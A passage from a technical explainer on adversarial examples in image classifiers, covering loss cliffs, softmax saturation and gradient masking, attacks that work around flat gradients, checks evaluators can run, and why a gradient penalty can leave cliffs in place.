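An image has 150,528 input values, and the average derivative was 0.051. Woods and colleagues attacked the network until it favoured a wrong class by 50 percentage points, which took an average change of 0.0033 per value (a harmonic mean over the attacks). Multiplying the number of values by the average derivative and the average change gives a ceiling of 25.3 on the change in each logit. The attack lowers the true class's logit and raises the wrong one's, so the ceiling on the combined change is about 50.7. The measured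 combined change averaged 26.1. They concluded that the linearity assumption seemed to hold for real networks.

The result is evidence against the idea that most adversarial examples lie beyond a cliff, because the logits would then tend to change by more than the gradients allow. But the evidence is weak, for two reasons.

- The ceiling assumes that every pixel change pushes the logit in the same direction. For a perturbation unrelated to the gradient, the pushes would mostly cancel, and the true linear prediction would be close to zero. A measured change of 26.1 could then come almost entirely from curvature and still pass the check.
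- The calculation multiplies averages, but an attack tends to change the pixels with large derivatives most. The largest derivative in an image averaged 3.9, about 76 times the overall average. The real linear prediction could therefore be well above or below 50.7.

Averaging over images could also hide a minority that have cliffs. A better check would be to multiply each image's gradient by the perturbation applied to it and compare the result with the actual change in its logits.

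### Flat regions where the model is wrong

In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) tracked the shape of the loss during an attack. They trained four kinds of image classifier (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They then attacked each network with ten steps of PGD, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255, and measured "relative sharpness" after every step.

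Relative sharpness describes how the loss curves when you change the weights w of the last layer, the one that turns the network's internal features into logits. It is the squared norm of w times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to those weights. For cross-entropy it simplifies to

κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the list of features and pⱼ is the probability of class j. On CIFAR-10, κ rose until about the third step and then fell to nearly zero, while the loss kept rising. The attack had carried the images into regions that were flat by this measure and where the network was confidently wrong. Walter and colleagues call such a region an uncanny valley. They also found it in some adversarially trained networks, but they needed stronger attacks to reach it.

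The formula for κ shows that a gentle slope can produce this pattern as well as a cliff. The sum in the formula depends only on how confident the network is, not on whether it is right or how far the image has moved. In the one-unit example, the sum is 0.013 at x = 0, rises to 0.5 at the decision boundary at x = 0.015, and falls back to 0.013 at x = 0.02. The gentler of the two cat-and-dog networks gives the same three values at x = 0, 0.5 and 0.9. As long as w and the size of φ stay about the same, any classifier that goes from confidently right to confidently wrong will show this rise and fall.

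The loss can also be steep where its curvature is low. At x = 0.02 in the one-unit example, its slope is 993, close to the maximum, because cross-entropy on the true class keeps rising almost linearly as the margin falls. According to the 2025 follow-up, gradients nearly vanish in these valleys. Softmax can't cause this if the loss uses the true class, but the logits themselves might be flat there.

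In the 2024 study, a single gradient step often took an image into a sharp region, where, by the formula, the network has become unsure. The gradient at the original image must therefore have pointed in a useful direction, even if the network's confidence made it tiny. A tiny gradient is enough because PGD with a limit on each pixel normally uses only the sign of each derivative. A useful gradient is hard to reconcile with flat logits at most test images.

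### Take-off points

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, the 2025 follow-up, has the closest published result to a measured loss cliff. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of a trained ResNet-18 by a factor s between 0.25 and 50, which multiplies all the logits by s without changing any prediction. They then tracked the loss along the path of a weak attack on the original network. The attack took 25 steps of length 0.001 in L2 and left 90.33% of the test images correctly classified.

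For s = 0.5, the loss in their example rose steadily from the first step. For s = 50, it stayed almost constant until a "take-off point", where it shot up. This point varied between images, and the flat stretch before it tended to be longer when κ was lower at the original image.

By g, d and h, a take-off point is a loss cliff, and it lies very close to the starting input, since the whole path is at most 0.025 long. But softmax saturation is enough to produce one. Suppose a two-class margin falls in a straight line from 2 to −0.5 over a distance of 0.025. At s = 1, the loss rises gently from 0.13 to 0.97. At s = 50, the scaled margin starts at 100, and the loss stays practically zero until the margin reaches zero at a distance of 0.02, then climbs to 25 over the remaining 0.005. The margin's initial slope is enough to predict this take-off point exactly.

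So saturation can cause loss cliffs in trained networks, and scaling up the logits makes them more abrupt. We can't tell from the experiment whether the logits also have flat stretches, because their gradients along the path aren't reported.

### How far does flatness protect an image?

Walter and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the loss can rise near an image where κ is small. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network that computes the features, r a lower limit on the size of the features, k the number of classes and q the number of features. For inputs of length at most 1, and weights at a minimum of the loss for that example, a step of length δ raises the loss by at most

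δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kqL⁶/(24r³)

The first term comes from the curvature at the image and disappears when κ is zero. The second limits how quickly the curvature itself can change, and it doesn't depend on κ. Even at a perfectly flat image, the theorem therefore limits the rise to ε only within a distance of

δ = (r/L²) · (24ε/(kq))^(1/3)

With ten classes, 512 features (as in a standard ResNet-18), r = 1, and ε = 2.3 (the rise that guarantees a change of class), the protected distance is about 0.22/L². That is 0.0022 if L is 10 and 0.000022 if L is 100. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee, so the true safe distance could be much larger.

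The dependence on L matters for cliffs because a steep drop near the image can make L large, and κ, which describes only the image itself, does not reveal the drop. An image can therefore have low sharpness and still have a cliff just outside a very small radius. Only a separate limit on L would rule this out.

### How much space do confident mistakes fill?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest that every image is close to inputs that a network confidently misclassifies. They studied the set of inputs to which a network gives more than 90% probability of a particular class. They sampled this set for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 90%. The samples varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas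 real images of one class varied in only about 10 by the same measure.

They argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the input space, so any image must be close to the set for every wrong class. Consistent with this, the network classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% when a strong set of attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

Some of the measured spread probably comes from the initial random noise, which already varies in every dimension. The noise can't explain all of it, because across 18 networks the more robust ones tended to have sets with fewer dimensions.

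If an input is in one of these sets for a wrong class, its true class has a probability below 10%, so its loss is above 2.3. The study therefore suggests that high-loss points are close to ordinary images, which means a small d and a large h. It doesn't measure g at those images, so it can't distinguish cliffs from steady slopes.

### Which networks are most likely to have them?

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary networks that were not trained to be flat, so it is a poor guide to networks trained with the penalty of Woods and colleagues, which flattens the logits at the training images. Gradient masking in published defences and the sudden collapse of training against single-step attacks suggest that defensive training can produce misleading gradients. It would be most useful to count cliffs in networks before and after defensive training.

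## How do loss cliffs mislead gradient-based attacks?

A gradient-based attack has no direction to follow where the loss is flat, so a robustness test that relies on one can count an image as safe when a misclassified image is right beside it.

### PGD on the one-unit example

PGD fails on the earlier one-unit classifier, with margin m(x) = 5 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.01), when it starts at x = 0 and can change x by up to 0.03 in steps of 0.01. PGD moves x by the step size times the sign of the gradient. The gradient at x = 0 is zero, so x never moves, however many steps PGD takes. The attack ends with a loss of 0.0067 and no adversarial example, although at x = 0.03 the margin is −15 and the loss is 15.

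Evaluators often start PGD from a random point instead. One third of the interval from −0.03 to 0.03 is past the edge at 0.01, and from there PGD climbs to x = 0.03 in at most two steps, but from the other two thirds it never moves. If every image in a test set had a cliff like this, one random start per image would give a measured robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly after the attack) of 67%, when the true figure is 0%. Ten starts per image would lower the measured figure to 1.7%.

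Restarts work this well only because the example has a single input. With an image and an L2 limit of 0.03, a random start would almost never cross the edge, because a random step moves very little in the one direction that leads over it.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

This failure is a form of gradient masking, in which gradients don't lead an attack to nearby adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and not for networks that learn misleading gradients during training. They studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven and to 55% for the other. The two defences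 without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the attacks did no better against them than the defences' inventors had reported.

Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of obfuscated gradient: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a list of yes-or-no answers to whether the value exceeds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. These answers change only at the thresholds, where they jump, so the derivative is zero or undefined everywhere. A ReLU cliff also has a zero gradient on its flat part, but a ReLU network never jumps, and the zero at x = 0 in the one-unit example is the correct derivative. The cliff fits only a looser part of the definition, which covers differentiable operations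 where following the gradient doesn't maximise the loss globally.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the image or the network on each run. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs to cancel out the noise. Averaging doesn't help at a ReLU cliff, because the gradient is zero on every run.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as a defence that runs one network's output through another many times. A cliff can produce the same symptom, but the cause is different, since the one-unit example has only a single step. Athalye and colleagues change variables so that the attack avoids differentiating through the long computation. This doesn't help at a cliff, because the gradient there is zero and a change of variables only multiplies it by another factor.

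A cliff is closest to a shattered gradient, but "obfuscated" is usually too strong a term because nobody designs a network to have a cliff. "Gradient masking" better describes a cliff that training produces.

### When softmax hides the slope

Softmax saturation is probably the most common cause of false flatness. It makes a confident network's loss gradient tiny. PGD can still work if it uses only the sign of each derivative, but not if 32-bit arithmetic has rounded the gradient to zero.

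Defensive distillation, an early defence, shows how training can cause this. It divides the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax during training, then drops the division when the network is in use. If the temperature is 100 and training brings the scaled margin to 5, the margin in use is 500. The computed gradient is exactly zero once the margin passes about 104, so the attack can't start. The nearest misclassified image is just as close as before, because multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction.

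Croce and Hein found vanishing gradients in a CIFAR-10 model. PGD was ineffective against it at the original logit scale, but estimated its robustness much more accurately once they divided the logits by a constant (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000).

Results from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, show how large the error can be. The set includes Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The CIFAR-10 model classified 81.30% of clean test images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.67%, but with a different loss and nine target classes per image, it reduced accuracy to 41.16%. An untargeted version of the same loss reduced accuracy to 44.50%, so most of the improvement came from changing the loss, not from adding targets.

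That loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(true logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The DLR loss skips the softmax, and its division removes any dependence on the scale of the logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 4, and the true class has the 10, the DLR loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes neither this loss nor its gradient with respect to the input, whereas cross-entropy falls from 0.05 to a value that 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An earlier loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the difference in the numerator. It also avoids the softmax but still depends on scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients.

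Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. On nine of them, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at least 10 percentage points higher than the targeted DLR version did. In the worst case, a model kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0% under DLR. Saturation explains why a loss that bypasses softmax helps so often, though it may not explain every gap.

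Any loss computed from the logits, including the DLR loss, still has zero gradient where the logits are flat, as they are at x = 0 in the one-unit example. A logit-based loss therefore removes the cliffs that softmax creates, but not the kind that worried Woods and colleagues.

### Masking without a defence

Ordinary training can also produce gradients that are exactly zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks with no defence to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper, using images of 40 × 50 pixels. They trained one of these networks, a ResNet-20, only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles. When they attacked it with PGD on 1,000 bubbles it had classified correctly, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for every bubble.

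For one ambiguous mark, the ResNet's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. With that gap, the other class's probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computation rounded to zero, leaving no usable gradient. Another mark that looked much the same had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, and its gradient was usable.

Mahmood and colleagues reduced the number of bubbles with a zero gradient at the first step from 1,000 to 179 by adding hundreds of thousands of ambiguous marks to the training set.

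They then compared two versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy as its loss and the other using the difference between the two logits. (The full DLR loss needs at least three classes.) The table gives the robust accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles.

| Largest change to any pixel | Cross-entropy | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% |
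| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% |

A limit of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image with any other image, so a working attack must always succeed, but the cross-entropy attack never did. The table also shows that masking and real robustness can occur together. The logit-difference attack also changed no predictions at 8/255, so the network was probably robust to changes of that size, even though the cross-entropy test couldn't show it.

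Random starts weren't a reliable fix here. Mahmood and colleagues point out that zero gradients were so common that an attack could hit another after its first step.

### Attacks that can get past flat logits

If the logits themselves are flat, an attack has to reach the sloping part by some means other than the gradient at the image. Very large steps sometimes help, but only if the gradient isn't exactly zero, since any step size multiplied by zero is still zero. On a few models in the AutoAttack tests, PGD did best with a step of twice the perturbation limit, which Croce and Hein compare to an informed random search.

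Another approach uses the geometry of the linear regions instead of the slope at the original image. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, pick random points around the image and find the linear region that contains each one. Inside a region the logits are affine, so finding the smallest change that reaches another class there is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. In the one-unit example, any point past 0.01 gives the margin 15 − 1000x, and the program returns x = 0.015, exactly where the class changes.

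The method would also solve the CIFAR-10 version of the example. A random point at a distance of 10 is past the edge almost half the time. The region beyond the edge extends back to within 0.01 of the image, so the program can return the nearest point where the class changes. Real networks are harder because they split the space into a huge number of regions, and the region around a distant point usually doesn't extend back towards the image.

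With the default settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions. On two tiny networks trained on MNIST, with 50 and 65 hidden units, this was enough to find the same smallest perturbation as an exact solver for all 50 test images. The widely used Carlini–Wagner attack needed perturbations 3% to 7% larger on average, and about 45% larger in the worst cases. On larger networks, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and random sampling is more likely to land in big regions, so the attack could miss a cliff in a narrow one. The attack also gets its starting point from DeepFool, a fast gradient-based attack that would need replacing if the logits were flat.

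Another option, which needs less computation, is to alter the derivative of ReLU. Athalye and colleagues do something similar with defences that contain a layer with no useful derivative. They run the network normally, but substitute a smooth approximation for that layer when computing the gradient. They note that this can also give a more useful gradient for a network that is already differentiable.

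Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, apply the idea to individual ReLU units. In what they call "wrong blocking", a unit's z is just below zero and the loss would rise if the unit came on, but ReLU's derivative is 0 there, so the gradient doesn't reflect this. Their method, ADV-ReLU, ranks such units and sets the derivative to 1 for a small share of them. Doing this for every unit that is off would distort the gradient too much. The method also blocks the gradient at some units just above zero, where a step could soon switch the unit off. When they added it to existing attacks on ImageNet networks, the attacks found smaller L2 perturbations.

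The hidden unit in the one-unit example fits the definition of wrong blocking, with z = −0.01 at x = 0. Setting its derivative to 1 changes the loss gradient from 0 to 6.7, so PGD moves right and over the cliff.

The trick fails when two active units cancel and make the logits flat. In the earlier example, m(x) = 1015 − 1000·ReLU(x + 1) − 1000·ReLU(0.01 − x), both units are on at x = 0, so there is no blocked gradient to release. ADV-ReLU's rule for units just above zero doesn't select them either, because the loss would rise if either unit's output rose, so the gradient stays at zero. This is a serious gap for networks trained with a gradient penalty, which rewards this sort of cancellation.

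Query-only attacks don't use gradients. Square Attack, the one in AutoAttack, makes random changes to the image, uses the classifier's scores to compute its loss, and keeps the changes that increase it. On a flat region, every change gives the same scores, so the attack makes no progress until a change happens to cross the region's edge. It therefore needs the steep region to be large enough to hit by chance.

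Square Attack did best against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. This makes the classifier discontinuous, so its output can jump suddenly. The defence's inventors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10.

| Attack on the k-winners-take-all model | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB, which uses the gradients of the logits | 79.28% |
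| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 20.44% |

With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, often by 7 to 10 points, so it can only complement them. The other three attacks in AutoAttack use gradients. If a network has flat logits at its test images, a good AutoAttack score could therefore depend mostly on Square Attack having failed. A random search like Square Attack can easily miss a narrow cliff.

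Transfer attacks don't use the target's loss surface. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a similar network with useful gradients, then tries them on the target. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) lists this as one of the ways attackers easily get past gradient masking in quantised networks, which round their numbers to save memory. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but the full-precision version has ordinary gradients that point in roughly the right direction. For a ReLU network with suspected cliffs, a natural substitute would be a copy with a smooth activation function. The attack works only if the copy is vulnerable in the same direction as the original, which it might not be if the cliff is peculiar to the original.

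### Was the BTR ARA inflated?

Woods and colleagues found a possible case of masking in their own results. They trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with a strong gradient penalty, once with ordinary ReLU and once with a ReLU with a rounded kink. The third row of the table is an ordinary ReLU network with a weaker penalty, which they chose so that its accuracy would be close to the rounded network's.

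| Activation and penalty | Clean accuracy | BTR ARA |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strong penalty | 56.5% | 0.0347 |
| Rounded ReLU, strong penalty | 78.0% | 0.0261 |
| ReLU, weaker penalty | 77.1% | 0.0194 |

With the strong penalty, rounding the ReLU's kink increased the attack ARA from 0.0110 to 0.0125 but reduced the BTR ARA by a quarter. One possible explanation is that the attack missed smaller perturbations on the ReLU network, which is the masking that Woods and colleagues suspected.

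Their attack makes this plausible. It starts at the original image, with no random step, and follows the derivative of the true class's softmax probability. It rescales the derivative to a fixed length at every step, so a small gradient doesn't slow it down, but it can't rescale a gradient of exactly zero. The BTR ARA also requires the attack to push the true class's probability down to 10%, often well beyond the point where the prediction changes, so the path is longer and has more places where the attack can get stuck.

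Another possible explanation is that the ReLU network with the strong penalty traded accuracy for robustness, since it was much less accurate on clean images. When the two kinds of network had similar accuracy, the rounded one had the higher BTR ARA. The results fit both explanations, and both could be partly right.

Woods and colleagues didn't run any query-only or transfer attacks, which don't use the network's own gradients and could have helped to settle the question. They argued that a gradient-based attack was enough because their methods only regularise the network or make its gradients less obfuscated. That argument is fair for the rounded ReLU but much weaker for the gradient penalty, which is designed to flatten the logits at the training images. If the flattening carries over to test images, it could leave a gradient-based attack without a direction to follow.

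### Checks an evaluator can run

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients. The table applies them to PGD starting at x = 0 in the one-unit example and to the same cliff beside a CIFAR-10 image with an L2 limit of 0.03.

| Warning sign | One input | CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | No: both fail | No: both fail |
| An attack without gradients beats one with them | Yes | Unlikely: random changes rarely cross the edge |
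| An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images | Yes | Yes |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | Yes: one sample in four | Almost never |
| A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful | Yes | Yes |

The two signs that involve raising the limit are the most dependable for this kind of cliff. They are quick to check, and the evaluator should check them image by image, since an average could hide a few images on which the attack never moves. The ballot networks showed both signs. For a VGG-16 trained with ambiguous marks, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy at 0% with a limit of 64/255 but at 45.3% with a limit of 255/255. An attack that works properly could not do worse at the larger limit. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses larger limits in the same way to test defences that compress an image before classifying it.

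The evaluator can then find out which kind of flatness is responsible by counting the images whose loss gradient is exactly zero at the first step, as Mahmood and colleagues did, and then repeating the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. If the attack now succeeds more often, softmax was flattening the loss even though the logits had a slope. If the gradients of the logits are also zero, rescaling won't help, and the evaluator needs one of the methods for flat logits.

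A gradient can also be non-zero and still useless. *Keep It Real* tests for this by replacing the gradient with random noise and running the attack again. For one compression-based defence, the noise worked about as well as the real gradient, which suggests that the defence's apparent robustness was due to masking.

Passing some of these checks doesn't rule out gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of attacks on an object detector, argues against masking partly because gradient-based attacks had a large effect and transfer attacks had little. This is reassuring, but transfer attacks can also fail because the substitute network is too different from the target. The study also reports that the effect changed steadily as the attack became stronger, and acknowledges that a full AutoAttack evaluation remains to be done.

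*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes the understanding of gradient masking as "still evolving" and says no single method handles deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems together. It also cites work by Li and others which found that training settings can trigger masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. Finding no masking in one network may therefore not rule it out in another trained by the same method with different settings.

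None of these checks identifies a cliff directly. An evaluator who has a nearby adversarial example from any successful attack can look for one by measuring the loss and logits at small intervals along the straight line from the original image to that example. If the logits change steadily while the loss stays flat and then rises sharply, the cliff comes from softmax. If the logits also stay flat before they drop, the cliff is the kind that Woods and colleagues described. This method can miss cliffs in other directions, and it can't be used if every attack fails.

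## Why can a gradient penalty leave a cliff in place?

A gradient penalty flattens a network at its training images, but the steep part of a cliff starts some distance from the image, often where a unit that is off at the image turns on. Training on that image has no effect on that unit. The penalty that Woods and colleagues proposed still made their networks much harder to attack, probably because most steep slopes affect the gradient at some other training image.

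### The penalty

For each training image, Woods and colleagues pick K of the logits at random and add this term to the classification loss:

ψ/(KN) · Σₖ Σⱼ |∂yₖ/∂xⱼ|^z

Here yₖ is one of the chosen logits, xⱼ is one of the N input values, and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. The power z is normally 2, which makes the inner sum the squared L2 norm of the logit's input gradient. On CIFAR-10, N is 3,072, so a logit with a gradient norm of 10 adds 100ψ/3,072, or about 0.033ψ. This is 0.13 at ψ = 4 and 7.2 at ψ = 220. For comparison, guessing at random among the ten classes gives a classification loss of 2.3.

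Choosing logits at random saves time, since penalising every logit on ImageNet would take 1,000 extra backward passes per image. One logit seems to be enough. Penalising 1, 2, 4 or 8 logits on CIFAR-10 gave accuracies between 84.5% and 85.0% and attack ARAs between 0.0082 and 0.0084.

Woods and colleagues wanted the penalty to make each training image a stable point. They describe it as a form of Lipschitz constraint, but it acts only at the training images, while a true Lipschitz constraint limits the slope everywhere. They criticise an earlier measure of robustness for sampling gradients at data points, which guarantees nothing about the behaviour in between, and the same objection applies to their penalty.

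Training also needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, and the penalty itself contains derivatives. The standard method is double backpropagation, which dates to work by Drucker and LeCun in the early 1990s. It runs a backward pass to get the input gradient, then differentiates through that pass. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the two passes as one network of twice the depth and derives the gradient for each weight and bias.

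### What the penalty can't change

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single logit:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Its input gradient at x is G, the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the units that are on at x. With z = 2, and leaving out the constant in front, the penalty is ‖G‖². Its derivatives are:

| Parameter | Unit on at x | Unit off at x |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight aⱼ | 2G·wⱼ | 0 |
| Input weights wⱼ | 2aⱼG | 0 |
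| Bias bⱼ | 0 | 0 |

The bias column is all zeros because bⱼ doesn't appear in G. The bias affects G only by helping to determine whether its unit is on, and a small enough change to it doesn't switch the unit unless x is exactly on the edge. Any penalty computed from G alone has the same zeros, so changing z makes no difference.

In the earlier one-unit example, m(x) = 5 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.01), the unit is off at x = 0, so training on that point can't move the edge at 0.01 or reduce the slope of 1,000 beyond it. This is true of the classification loss as well as the gradient penalty, because an off unit contributes nothing to the logits at x = 0. Only something that acts on the weights directly, such as weight decay, would soften the cliff.

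Woods and colleagues show that, for a single layer with every unit on, the gradient penalty is the same as weight decay. They also tested whether the penalty could replace weight decay. Removing weight decay from the convolutional weights lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 77.7% and attack ARA from 0.0131 to 0.0126. These drops are consistent with weight decay shrinking weights that the penalty misses, but weight decay could also have helped in other ways.

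The zeros also appear in deep networks. Etmann proves that if the activation is ReLU and the penalty is on the logits, the penalty's derivative with respect to every bias in every layer is zero wherever it exists. Training therefore takes less computation, because double backpropagation can skip one of its usual passes. A plain network with L layers needs 4L − 1 layer operations instead of 5L − 2, or 175 instead of 218 for 44 layers.

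Etmann also fitted a small ReLU network to a sine curve and varied one bias with everything else fixed. The slope at a chosen input stayed constant until a unit switched, then jumped. The penalty is therefore a step function of the bias. A large change to the bias might lower it, but gradient descent won't make that change because the derivative is zero between jumps. Averaging the penalty over a batch of 256 inputs made the steps smaller and closer together, and Etmann offers this as the reason training with such penalties works in practice. But the derivative with respect to the bias is still zero for each input between jumps, so it is also zero for the average, however large the batch.

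*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already noted that gradient penalties do not update the biases when the activation is piecewise linear. It reports no training problems from the jumps and suggests that a single update rarely switches many units for a given input.

An attack that follows the input gradient, such as PGD, has a similar problem. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) points out that when an input is on the edge of a linear region, gradient descent rarely explores directions that would switch on the unit creating that edge. PGD and the penalty both use the gradient at the image, so they can miss the same cliff.

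(Real networks can depart from this derivation. The ResNet-44 of Woods and colleagues uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer by statistics that depend on earlier biases, so those biases may get a small derivative during training.)

### How the penalty can create a cliff

The penalty can also turn a visible slope into a cliff, by balancing units that are on. Consider this margin:

m(x) = c − s·ReLU(x + 1) − t·ReLU(0.01 − x)

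Initially, s = 1000, t = 0 and c = 1005, so the margin falls steadily from 5 at x = 0. The slope there is t − s, and the penalty is (t − s)². If gradient descent adjusts only s and t, it lowers s and raises t by equal amounts until both are 500. If the classification loss then resets c to 510, the margin at x = 0 is 5 again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at x = 0 | −1000 | 0 |
| Slope just past x = 0.01 | −1000 | −500 |
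| Distance to the nearest change of class | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The network has become more robust, because the nearest misclassified input is four times as far away. But it also now has a cliff, and PGD starting at x = 0 never moves, so an evaluator relying on that attack would wrongly record the input as completely safe. Once the slope at x = 0 is zero, the penalty stops acting on both units, so more training with it wouldn't remove the slope that remains away from x = 0.

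*DREG* (2026) notes that a deep network's overall input gradient can look well behaved while individual layers amplify or distort the signal. It penalises the derivatives of each layer, and reports that this consistently did better in its experiments than penalising the input gradient. A layer-wise penalty could act on the two balanced units above, since both are on. It would still miss a ReLU unit that is off, because the layer's derivatives through that unit are zero.

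### Penalising the loss gradient

Drucker and LeCun's original method penalises the gradient of the loss, not of the logits. This penalty does reach some biases. With two classes, it equals (1 − p)²‖∇m‖², where p is the probability of the true class. The biases affect p, and for a unit that is on, the derivative with respect to its bias is

−2p(1 − p)²·aⱼ·‖∇m‖²

where aⱼ is now the unit's weight in the margin. Gradient descent therefore moves the bias in whichever direction increases the margin. For a unit that is off, the derivative is still zero, as Etmann's general formula for ReLU networks confirms. The derivative is also zero for every unit if the margin is flat at the image.

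This route to the biases doesn't help much with cliffs, because it lowers the penalty by making the network more confident. If the margin rises from 2 to 5 while its slope stays at 10, the penalty falls from 1.42 to 0.0045. The logit penalty of Woods and colleagues avoids this form of softmax saturation because it doesn't depend on p, but it pushes the logits themselves to be flatter.

### What the penalty achieved on CIFAR-10

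Woods and colleagues trained their ResNet-44 with ordinary ReLU units and five strengths of penalty. The first row is the same network without it.

| ψ | Clean accuracy | Attack ARA | BTR ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |
| 0.55 | 92.5% | 0.0022 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 92.4% | 0.0039 | 0.0048 |
| 30 | 90.2% | 0.0059 | 0.0080 |
| 220 | 84.5% | 0.0083 | 0.0135 |
| 12,000 | 56.5% | 0.0110 | 0.0347 |

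The best trade-off is at ψ = 4, where the attack ARA is three times the baseline and accuracy hasn't fallen. Beyond that, more robustness comes with lower accuracy. Raising ψ from 220 to 12,000 increases the attack ARA by a third but lowers accuracy by 28 percentage points.

Attack ARA understates how much the required perturbation size changes, because attack ARA also falls when accuracy does. By the earlier approximation, ½·S·(A − N), the network does no better than chance at an RMSE of about 0.003 without the penalty, 0.009 at ψ = 4 and 0.047 at ψ = 12,000.

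The label ψ = 220 in these results is doubtful, because Woods and colleagues also give it for the weaker-penalty ReLU network in the previous section, which has an accuracy of 77.1% and an attack ARA of 0.0102. They report that accuracy usually varies between runs by about 0.2 percentage points and ARA by about 0.0001, so chance can't explain the difference from the row above. The two networks probably had different settings.

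The penalty lowers accuracy partly because it flattens the logits whether or not the prediction is right. If the network gives the wrong class a logit of 2 and the right class a logit of 1, the penalty makes it harder for training to reverse their order. Woods and colleagues added a term that pulls all the logits towards zero to counter this, but in their fixed-ψ test, accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.9%.

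### Why it helps despite the blind spot

A unit that is off at one image is usually on at others, and the penalty acts on it there. Suppose a one-layer network has a cliff beside a CIFAR-10 image x₀. One unit switches on at a distance of 0.01 from x₀ along some direction u, and a second cancels its slope at 0.02. The steep region is a slab 0.01 thick that extends through the whole input space. If the 50,000 training images have a standard deviation of 0.25 along u, and x₀ is near the middle, about 800 of them are inside the slab. With a slope of 1,000, each would add a penalty of about 326ψ. Training would be very unlikely to leave that slope unchanged, even though x₀ itself adds no penalty.

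A deeper network can make a cliff harder for the penalty to remove. A unit in a later layer may activate only where several earlier units jointly meet a condition, which can confine the steep part to a small pocket that contains no training images. The penalty would then have no effect on that unit at any training image.

Shared weights make such a pocket harder to maintain. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions, up to 1,024 in a 32 × 32 image, and each position acts as a separate hidden unit. If the unit at one position is off, the penalty can still shrink its weights through units that are on at other positions. The network also uses these weights for every other image.

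The loss of accuracy suggests that the penalty smoothed the network instead of just moving its steep slopes away from the training images. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the network with the cliff fitted the data with zero penalty. If ResNet-44 could easily have done the same for 50,000 images, its accuracy needn't have fallen to 56.5%. Its training accuracy also never reached 100% under the penalty, and Woods and colleagues conclude that the network couldn't fit the data while keeping its derivatives near zero. So the case they warned about, in which the gradient is exactly zero at every training image, probably didn't arise in these networks.

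They also tried two larger networks at ψ = 12,000, each with about four times as many parameters. Doubling the width raised accuracy to 59.3% and the attack ARA to 0.0118. Making the network four times as deep lowered them to 55.2% and 0.0104. The extra parameters didn't let either network satisfy the penalty without a large loss of accuracy.

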